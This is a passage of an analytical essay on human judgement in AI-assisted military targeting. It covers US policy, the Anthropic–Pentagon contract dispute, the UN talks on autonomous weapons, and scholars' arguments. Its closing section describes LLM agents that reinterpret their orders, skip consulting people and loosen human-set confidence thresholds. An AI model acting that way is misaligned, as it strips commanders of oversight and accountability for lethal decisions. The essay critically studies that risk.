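- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets
- compliance with international law, treaties, ROE and department policy.

A person on the loop would satisfy the first four, so the draft doesn't require anyone to approve each attack either. It would, however, turn the existing policy of senior review into law, which a new defense secretary could not rewrite. The records might be the most useful item, because investigators could use them to find out what a weapon had detected before it attacked. A repository of failures and near misses would also help others avoid the same mistakes. The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic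 conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft is firmest on nuclear weapons, forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. It would also bar the military from planning attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That provision could cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which the directive probably doesn't cover. But NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't define that judgement, so a commander who spent 20 seconds on each target might claim to have met the requirement.

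The bill's human-judgement provisions are not yet law and could still change or disappear. Congress had apparently not finished the bill in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about a separate plan for an autonomous warfare command.

### What officials promise

American officials describe a stricter rule than the one in these texts. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 keeps a person in the loop whenever the armed forces use autonomous capabilities, but the directive contains no such requirement. In a more careful statement to Bloomberg, the department promised a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions", without specifying which decisions are critical, and added that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

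The second half of that statement may well be true. Aegis and Patriot can select targets and fire by themselves, but they follow conditional rules that the department may not count as AI. Even so, the second half describes only current practice, which the directive would let the armed forces change after a review.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, came closer to the written policy. According to the news agency AP, he told a conference that he could imagine AI someday determining what to hit, provided people are confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". That condition concerns the weapon's reliability and can be met without a person approving each target.

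National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in October 2026 the Army ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" (artillery and missiles) and combat vehicles by the 2028 financial year. Some of these systems may only drive or load themselves, but any that select their own targets would normally need the senior review.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update and co-wrote the nine-country experimental study of automation bias, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a revised directive because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions to use force. Such a law would at least give the officials' promise a legal basis.

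### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to set a stricter limit through its contract, which would have ruled out use in fully autonomous weapons and in the mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. Hegseth insisted that the contract allow all uses the Pentagon considered lawful, and Anthropic refused.

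According to AP, Trump then tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. The Cove dates the order ending the company's federal contract to 27 February. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for northern California, issued a preliminary injunction. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay. Neither ruling decided the case. In June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a provider of AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks.

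Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A manufacturer is in a good position to know its product's faults. The Pentagon also has reason not to let a private company decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and soldiers need to know that a system they depend on will work during a battle.

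The supply-chain label is harder to defend than the demand, because a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can usually buy from someone else. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented and coercive. A defender could reply that a supplier able to withdraw a model in wartime creates a weakness whatever its motives, and that replacing a model already built into Maven takes time.

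If the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets, Anthropic's limit on weapons would have barely restricted the Pentagon in 2026 and would have changed little on the battlefield. The larger disagreement was about who could change the rule later. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon could put Claude into an autonomous weapon as soon as the senior officials approved one, whereas Anthropic's terms would also have required the company's consent.

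#### Can a supplier's terms limit a design?

Signing a contract clause changes nothing in the software, so the clause is not a design-time limit. An operator in a secure building could break it without the company knowing, and if the company found out, it could only complain, sue or stop supplying the model. The clause resembles ROE in that people can obey it or break it, and can replace it within a day.

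Training the model to refuse would be closer to a real limit, since an officer in a command post can't retrain it. But the refusals would be unreliable, because the model may not be able to tell how its output will be used. If someone asks Claude to rank ten vehicles by how threatening they look, the list could go to a commander or straight to a missile, depending on how people have connected the model to other systems. Leaving out any link between the model and a weapon's firing circuit would be the firmest limit, but a company that supplies only the model has little control over whether someone adds one.

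The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions lasting up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reads the second requirement as ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

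The rule against suppliers having a "capability to prevent use" would clearly prohibit a remote off switch controlled by the supplier. A limit built into the product seems compatible with the rule if the government knew about it and accepted it when it bought the system. A contract clause that forbids a use is less clear, and may depend on whether a legal right to object counts as such a capability.

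Even a perfect limit would apply only to one supplier's product. Under the memorandum, the Pentagon must also bring in advanced models from several companies, so if one refuses to support autonomous weapons, a competitor can accept the work. Only the government can limit what the armed forces do regardless of who supplies them.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar objects that the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not address the more common problem. Claude ranked targets for people to approve in the Iran war, which such a ban would not prevent. Villar argues that software which generates target profiles deprives operators of the context they need to judge whether an attack is lawful, so their approval becomes nominal. Software that only presents information would leave that judgment to them.

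This claim seems right for a commander who receives a label and a score and has a minute to decide. It is too strong in general, because a commander who can watch the lorry for an hour can recover much of the context, even if software pointed the lorry out to her. In the West Point experiment, cadets who could compare the advice with a picture rejected most of the wrong advice. But Villar is correct that a person's approval does not prove that the person used judgement, and neither Anthropic's terms nor Directive 3000.09 addresses the difference between approval and judgement.

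CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring tools like Maven under the directive. This would add a good deal of work to a process that already lacks staff. Software whose operators select every target would still count as semi-autonomous and escape senior review, so the change would do little about approvals unless the new rules stated what the person giving them must check.

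### Other countries' standards

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove. An earlier British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In ordinary English, oversight is weaker than control, since a person can oversee a machine without directing it. All three wordings leave someone else to decide what is appropriate for a particular strike.

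France is stricter in requiring that a human remain in the loop. It rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones, according to Rabechault and Zamora. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, of the French defence ministry's AI agency, told them that a commander exercises "appropriate control", whose scope depends on the operation and how critical the system is.

Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026. It requires AI to be lawful, to follow the department's principles, and to have controls in proportion to the risk. The Cove's article for Australian officers shows how little guidance this gives a commander. In its example, an ally's software sends a commander a recommendation at 2.47 am, with a confidence score of 0.94. She has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for her legal officer. She has to ask him over the radio whether they are working to the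 ally's standard or their own, because her training gave her no procedure for this. In practice, the article says, Australians deployed with allies work to whichever standard the ally has built into its tool. They are still bound by Australian law, even though the ally's engineers chose what appears on their screens.

Israel's public position directly addresses decision support. Its military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and rejected the figures in Abraham's report as baseless. A database that marks people as suspected fighters is also a tool for nominating targets, although the word "database" suggests that it only stores information. If officers followed it, the military's rule that analysts must examine each target independently would be stricter than anything in Directive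 3000.09.

China's best-known statements are diplomatic papers, not orders to its forces. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that no human intervenes at any point in the task and that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started. In a 2022 paper, it called weapons with such features unacceptable but accepted highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time. A drone with a working off switch could fall outside the unacceptable category even if nobody approved its targets.

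The table compares these standards as they apply to a single strike.

| Standard | Who must decide | What they must know | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | A commander or operator, though not target by target if the weapon is autonomous | How the weapon works, its status and how to switch it off | Probably not, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
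| US Senate committee's draft | People who can supervise the system and stop it | Enough monitoring data to keep control | Partly, through the provision on planning attacks |
| Anthropic's proposed terms | A person, for the final decision to use force | Not specified | No; people could still use Claude to rank targets |
| Britain, JSP 936 | People exercising "appropriate human oversight" | Depends on the context | Probably; The Cove applies the standard to AI recommendations |
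| France | A commander exercising "appropriate control" | Depends on the system and the operation | Yes, in the ethics committee's opinion that command must assess the situation |
| Australia | The commander | No published standard yet | Yes in principle, but without a standard for targeting |
| Israel, as its military describes its rules | Analysts, who examine each target, and the people who approve the strike | Enough to assess the target independently of the software | Yes |
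| China's UN papers | People able to suspend the weapon | Not specified | No |

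## The United Nations talks on human judgement and control

Most national standards leave each state to decide what "appropriate" human judgement is. States have been trying for more than a decade to agree on a common standard for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties and regulates weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. The parties generally decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

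In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft, called the "rolling text", as the talks went on.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

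The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the expert group that it and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it co-founded, had consistently called for such control over the use of force. Many governments started from that phrase, as Belgium recalled in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

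The compromise wording was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, its supporters in 2025 included Australia, Brazil, Germany, Britain and the Red Cross, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Austria and Belgium accepted it but would have preferred to include "meaningful".

The term "context-appropriate", like "appropriate" in the American directive, lets the requirement vary from one weapon to another, so a state can claim that its circumstances called for very little control. Sri Lanka warned that armed forces could easily use "operational context" to lower the threshold.

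The requirement then weakened in stages. A November 2024 draft prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft stated only that such judgement and control "is needed". The 2026 drafts dropped "context-appropriate" and dealt with context in a separate paragraph. In August the chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment".

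Delegations argued about that reversal for much of a day. Israel welcomed it because the old order could suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it might include a machine controlling itself. Finland gave an example in the same session when it said a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack. The chair's version partly addressed Pakistan's objection by adding that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly".

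### What the December 2025 draft required

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, listed what states should do to ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, with due regard for ethics.
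- Ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.
- Ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.
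- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Elsewhere the draft called for realistic testing, training, understandable controls and measures against automation bias.

Most items on the list are mission settings, which ROE could easily contain. Suppose the fictional drone company had a drone that attacks rocket launchers by itself. The brigade could meet much of the list with an order to attack only launchers, only in the northern zone, for two hours and no more than three times, with a way to recall the drone. A human would have to make the legal assessment, but nobody would have to look at each launcher before the drone fired. Requiring such a check would have amounted to banning these weapons, which the draft characterised as able to engage targets without an operator's intervention.

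Norway called the limit on the number of engagements a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent, because the weapon would need some kind of reauthorisation after reaching it. By 1 September 2026 the chair's proposal had dropped the broader "scale of operation", including this limit. The Red Cross, Nigeria and Norway asked for the limit to be restored, while Denmark welcomed the deletion.

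### The text agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. In den Bosch described the result at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) listed what the last round of changes removed.

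| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Still based on capability, with an exclusion where people have chosen the specific target or group of targets |
| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | "International law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair; only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch |
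| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Use prohibited | Restrictions kept |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Understanding the weapon | Responsible people can adequately anticipate its effects | Its use and anticipated effects can be understood |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States to refrain, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Removed |
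| Design and development | Rules to be taken into account in design, development and use | References to design and development removed |

The disagreement over applicable law may be smaller than it looks. When the United States proposed wording like the chair's, Norway understood that wording to include human rights law wherever that law applies in armed conflict.

On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. Without this paragraph, the text gives less guidance on choices made before a weapon reaches a commander.

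Some safeguards remained in the text at least until the last evening. In a statement on 4 September, recorded by the United Nations, Türkiye still referred to legal reviews and to a clause on mission parameters. It interpreted that clause as allowing autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised. Türkiye also said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard, and that "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has.

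### What the United States and Russia removed

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day. Cameras were off and civil society observers had been asked to leave. Citing documents it had reviewed and three people familiar with the discussions, the Post said the two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack.

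The report about the two words is well supported. Human Rights Watch also says that Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the deletions. But the two words were also missing from the December draft. Human Rights Watch had complained that the chair dropped them from an earlier version, and Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, recorded similar complaints in January. The words returned during 2026 and were still in dispute on 3 September, so the last-minute changes undid an improvement made that year.

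Russia explained in open session on 2 September that the terms predictability, traceability and explainability were unclear, and offered to help define them, according to the United Nations transcript. Pakistan replied that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and that this judgement is meaningful only if the weapon behaves consistently. It added that investigators need traceability and explainability to determine afterwards who was responsible.

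Pakistan had the better argument, though Russia had a point about definitions. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Britain agreed that predictability, explainability and traceability have no distinct legal meaning, but noted that they are widely used technical terms. Australia and Singapore suggested adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would have avoided demanding perfect prediction. "Adequately" would still have had no defined threshold, but the final text's requirement that people can understand the weapon's effects also lacks one.

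The report about human review of targets is harder to confirm. The closest provision in the December draft called for a human to assess legal obligations, which is much less than checking every target. The chair's August 2026 proposal required humans to determine, from the anticipated effects of an attack, that using the weapon would comply with the law. Israel objected that this might require a human determination for each use. Even that would have been weaker than checking each target, since a single use could involve several. The Post may have seen stronger wording from the closed sessions, or its description may simplify the clause on legal assessment. The drafts debated in public contain no general duty to verify every target the AI identifies.

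On 1 September, the United States explained its objection to the assessment clause. It argued that humanitarian law always requires some assessment of a weapon's anticipated effects, including expected harm to civilians, but that this is not an assessment of "legal obligation". It proposed a separate clause on that subject. It also wanted to strengthen a provision that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, arguing that the law requires them to do so as necessary. But it wanted to require measures for cancelling an attack only "to the extent feasible".

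Other states also wanted looser wording. China, which preferred to keep "human control", objected to listing limits on duration and area. Israel wanted the measures to apply only "where appropriate", and Australia refused to make them compulsory in all circumstances. The Red Cross had argued earlier in the session against weakening the measures or making them optional, saying they were already a minimum and set no specific thresholds.

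### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, about 55% of its members. The convention's members decide by consensus, so this majority could not open negotiations by itself. As the Review Conference began on 16 November, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations.

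After five days, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, Anews reported. They will also recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

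The experts previously had only to formulate the "elements" of an instrument, but now they have to produce the instrument itself. Opponents of a treaty have not committed to one and can still refuse it when the group decides on the instrument's legal force.

### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of binding rules argue that general principles leave too much to interpretation. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Sri Lanka argued that guilt for a war crime depends on a person's intent and knowledge, which are hard to establish if a commander's control consisted only of technical settings. The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It points out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

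Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It sees no convincing case for further restrictions and argues that these weapons could reduce harm. Israel also considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, and treats human judgement and control as possible ways to comply with it rather than a separate rule. According to ThePrint, the United States takes a similar view of new binding instruments.

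Autonomous weapons might reduce harm, which is a serious reason not to ban every one. But nobody can verify that benefit without testing how predictably a weapon behaves, and predictability was one of the terms Russia considered too unclear to include.

A binding treaty would also matter less than its supporters hope if it only repeated the September text. Human Rights Watch said that the first five paragraphs of prohibitions and restrictions in the December draft largely repeated existing humanitarian law. A ban on weapons that target people would add a real limit, as would a cap on the number of engagements before a commander has to authorise more. Armed forces could put either limit into their ROE now, without a treaty, but a later commander or government could remove it.

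### Targeting software outside the text

The September text covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. On the last day, in den Bosch recorded how the group understood the exclusion for a "specific group of targets". The exclusion applies to targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system identifies which objects belong to it, the text still covers the weapon.

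This resembles the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but the group improved on it by declining to classify systems by purpose. The classification depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its developers say they intended.

A drone that hunts for launchers in the northern zone would be covered, but software that finds the same launchers and submits them as targets for a commander's approval would not, because it has no weapon of its own and the commander determines the target. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, one delegation argued that once people have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human".

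That would be true if the commander had examined the evidence. If she spent only 20 seconds on a name from Lavender, or relied on the outdated record behind the strike in Minab, it is doubtful. A designer could even exclude a weapon from the text's scope by adding an approval step that the weapon cannot skip, however little the approver knows about the target.

The omission follows from the group's mandate, which was limited to lethal autonomous weapons. Humanitarian law still binds a commander who uses targeting software. The December draft's clause on automation bias could have helped people who approve an AI's recommendations, but it applied only to weapons that can attack without human approval.

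## Whether judgement exercised in advance can replace judgement at the strike

Some writers on military AI argue that people judge better long before a strike than in its last seconds. Others reply that someone has to judge each attack on the facts at the time.

Armed forces already accept some judgement exercised in advance. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, gave Jordan Schneider an example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*: a pilot believes an enemy radar is a lawful target and fires a missile that, like the AMRAAM, finds its target with its own seeker. Nobody controls the missile after launch, and the radar might be on top of a school. Such weapons have been in use since the 1980s and are far more accurate than Second World War area bombing.

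*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. The drone carried cameras and a computer chip but apparently no antenna. Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had guided itself, in which case nobody could have called it off.

The dispute is therefore about how early the judgement can be made and how much it can cover. The pilot judges one radar shortly before the missile hits, whereas an engineer may set a classifier's cut-off a year earlier, for every vehicle the software will classify.

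### Santoro's white van

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, makes the case for deciding early in his essay for the Modern War Institute. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any method of choosing targets will miss some threats and strike some harmless people, and nobody can eliminate both errors at once.
2. How to balance these errors is a matter of doctrine, law and political accountability, so the answer shouldn't depend on which officer is on duty.
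3. An operator in combat has no more information than the software, is worse at processing it, and is under stress.
4. Armed forces should therefore settle the balance when they design the system, and should not rely on last-minute overrides as the main safeguard.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers know little else about it. If one of 200 white vans in the district carries a bomb, a van identified only by its colour has a 0.5% chance of being that van. Soldiers therefore look at context, such as how the van moves, the time of day, and whether it is near a known threat. If the bomber's van were 20 times as likely as the others to loiter on a patrol's route, seeing a van do so would raise the chance to about 9%.

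Santoro disputes the common view that reading such cues is a job for humans. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort. He also answers people who think every battle is too novel for a model by arguing that a situation that defeats a model trained on extensive operational data will probably defeat one exhausted operator too.

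This overlooks evidence that is informative but occurs only once. A soldier may recognise the van's driver as the baker who sold him bread that morning. No engineer could have planned for that, but the soldier is relying on information the software lacks, not on vague intuition. Santoro's conclusion allows for such cases, because he rejects overrides by an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which is sometimes false. At Minab, for instance, a reviewer could have found the school's website in minutes.

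Whether overrides help also depends on the software's accuracy. If Lw is the loss from a wrongful strike and Lm the loss from a missed threat, overrides do more good than harm when

**wrong nominations rejected × Lw > right nominations rejected × Lm**

Suppose a wrongful strike does nine units of harm and a missed threat does one, and an operator rejects half of the wrong nominations and a tenth of the right ones. If 10 of 100 nominations are wrong, she prevents five wrongful strikes, or 45 units of harm, and misses nine threats, or 9 units. If only one in 100 is wrong, she prevents 4.5 units on average and causes 9.9, so removing her would reduce harm. Santoro's argument therefore holds for very accurate software and hurried operators, but not for software like that on the valley road, where only 18 of 67 alerts were right.

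Santoro would keep operators as monitors who look for signs that the whole system is going wrong. This is sensible, but monitors need to find out about mistakes. Suppose the share of strikes that are wrongful rises from 10% to 30%, and the unit learns whether a strike was wrongful in one case out of five. After 20 strikes at the higher rate, it will have learned this for about four of them. If it stops the system after two confirmed mistakes, there is about a 65% chance that it won't have stopped by then, and the software will have caused about six wrongful strikes.

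*Crimes of Dispassion* raises a moral objection to Santoro's wish for consistency. It accepts that any large task needs systems, but holds that there should be limits on systematising violence, which has been a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Santoro could answer that ROE also systematise violence, and do so to restrain it. That is a good answer if the people who set the balance choose well. If they choose badly, consistency means that their choice applies to every strike, whereas a hundred officers deciding separately would probably include some who refused.

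### What Ramos's mistake shows

Judgement on the spot can fail badly, as Ray Ramos recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). In August 2009, the US Army Ranger platoon he led was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

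He concedes that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine decide to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. In his view, AI compares what it senses with statistical patterns but does not judge.

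The shooting is evidence for AI as an adviser. It also shows that several reports can agree and still be wrong, perhaps because the intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy. It does not show that a machine would have done worse, since there was no machine to compare. Ramos's case against autonomous weapons rests on the separate claim that software can't interpret an ambiguous scene, which researchers could test by giving soldiers and software the same footage. The claim looks weaker now that language models can interpret conflicting reports. Ramos also thinks that targets are easy to distinguish in the sky, but the Patriot crew's shooting down of the Tornado suggests otherwise.

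Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. This criticism applies less to Ramos than to most critics, because he begins with his own mistake. But he then needs a reason to prefer a fallible human to a fallible machine. The reason may be that he could explain what he had seen and why he gave the order, and could be held accountable for it.

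### Whether approval can supply a legal assessment

Villar rejects both early judgement and the usual kind of late approval. Humanitarian law requires people who plan or decide on an attack to assess whether it is lawful, and Villar's argument starts from this duty. Some of these assessments depend on what is happening at the time. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection only while doing so.

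Suppose a villager who belongs to no armed group drives ammunition to a rocket crew on Monday and sells vegetables on Tuesday. A designer could not have foreseen either trip. Software that combines the man's phone records and movements might still mark him as a target on Tuesday, and an officer who sees only that mark cannot tell that he has regained his protection from attack. She can therefore approve the strike without being able to make the assessment the law requires. Villar considers her little better placed than someone who launches an autonomous weapon.

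The best reply is that commanders have always relied on summaries. An analyst can establish what the man is doing today, a lawyer can advise on his status, and the commander can reasonably accept their work without watching the video herself. This seems right, but somebody with access to the context still has to make the assessment before the commander can rely on it. If the software marked the man and everyone else forwarded the mark, no person has made that assessment.

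Villar also argues that armed forces adopt such software to make controversial targeting look legitimate. Some officials may hope for that, but Villar offers little evidence about their motives, and the software's speed is reason enough to buy it. The legal argument doesn't depend on this claim about motives.

### DiNapoli's test for the whole system

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks whether a human is in the loop is the wrong question to debate. His example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. An operator presses a button to authorise it to fire, but has so little time that some critics consider him out of the loop. In DiNapoli's view, "in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person must do, so it covers both someone who understands the situation and someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on.

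DiNapoli would replace the idea of a human in the loop with a test of meaningful human control, which he applies to finding and selecting targets as well as to weapons. Control is generally meaningful if a human can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise it when they design and test a system, operate it, or supervise it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father walking through a park with his own child and a neighbour's. The father has spent years teaching his own child to stop at the road, so he can rely on a spoken instruction. He stays closer to the neighbour's child, ready to grab her hand.

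Looking at the whole system is an improvement because it includes the cut-off, the training data and the screen design. But the stages can't always substitute for one another. Testing can show that a classifier is right in 95% of cases, but only someone watching at the time of the strike can see a family come out of the farmhouse. For this reason the ICRC, quoted by DiNapoli, doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when a weapon selects its targets.

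He replies that controlling a system doesn't require controlling each result. Someone making popcorn can't control every kernel but can stop the microwave if the popcorn starts to burn. But the analogy is limited, because the law applies to every attack, while a single burnt kernel matters little.

His test also depends on what counts as understanding. He notes that Kepler understood the motion of the planets through observation, decades before Newton explained it, and suggests that extensive testing can give people similar knowledge of an opaque AI system. That is a good answer to anyone who demands an explanation of every calculation. But the comparison with planets is weaker in war, because enemy soldiers change their behaviour to deceive whoever is observing them.

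DiNapoli himself gives a case where advance rules fall short. An autonomous Reaper drone follows enemy fighters from a crowded street into a quieter one and fires, killing some civilians nearby. One block further on, no civilians would have been nearby. He considers the strike lawful but argues that a human might have waited out of humanity. Its lawfulness is doubtful, because attackers must take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, and waiting one more block seems feasible. A programmer could add a rule about waiting, as Santoro would presumably suggest, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

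### Agents that interpret their orders

The hardest case for judgement exercised in advance is a system that decides for itself what its instructions mean. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers agents built on large language models, which plan steps towards a goal, use tools such as sensors and databases, check the results and try again. A commander could tell such an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent might then detect that three cameras had picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes. Older systems could pursue such a goal only if someone had programmed or trained them to do so in advance.

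Davidovic names four features that make these agents useful and also weaken human judgement:

- **Initiative:** the agent sends a drone for a second look, or decides that it needn't ask a person.
- **Interpretation:** it decides what conflicting reports mean, and may interpret the rules about when to consult someone.
- **Goal-directedness:** it splits an order into smaller goals and changes their priority as the situation changes.
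- **Dynamic memory:** it uses past cases to treat new ones differently. If tree shade altered a vehicle's colour last time, it may accept a lower confidence score this time.

The last example directly undermines Santoro's proposal, because the agent would adjust the balance of errors that people had set in advance. Ramos fears that machines cannot interpret a scene, while Davidovic fears the consequences when they do.

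Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it helps explain an outcome, and that gathering and combining intelligence largely determines who gets attacked. When an agent does that work, in Davidovic's view, neither the designers' intentions nor the commander's can adequately explain why it chose one target over another. Davidovic concludes that the agent's users cannot meet the requirement for human judgement and control.

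Davidovic considers three objections:

| Objection | Davidovic's reply |
|---|---|
| People exercised judgement when they built and tested the agent. | Too many of the agent's own choices lie between their judgement and the strike. |
| People can supervise the agent. | It does too much, too fast. They would need another AI system to help, which would have to interpret things too. |
| A person still makes the final decision. | The agent chose the evidence for that decision. |

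To support the last reply, Davidovic imagines a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect owns the right type of gun and that someone resembling him was near the murder scene. The officer leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith, and the officer's omission best explains her mistake.

The comparison is good, but it suggests a remedy. Legal systems accept that prosecutors can exercise judgement, but they require police to hand over evidence that helps the defence, and they let a defence lawyer look for more. A commander could likewise have an analyst search for reasons against a strike, using sources that the agent didn't select. If the analyst found the equivalent of the alibi, the commander's decision would explain a good deal about the outcome.

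Davidovic's third premise is also a matter of degree. If the drone company's commander orders an agent to find rocket launchers in one valley, her order explains why it looked for launchers but not why it picked a particular lorry. The problem isn't unique to language models, since the Patriot's classification criteria had also shaped what its crew saw. But investigators could find those criteria afterwards. An agent's choices may depend on weeks of accumulated memory, and it might not make the same choice again from the same data.

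Test results still apply to some extent, provided that the agent in use resembles the one tested. An armed force could clear the agent's memory before each mission, but this would make the agent less useful, since it would forget what it had learned about the valley. The force could instead put the cut-off in ordinary code that the model cannot reinterpret, which is the kind of safeguard Davidovic recommends.

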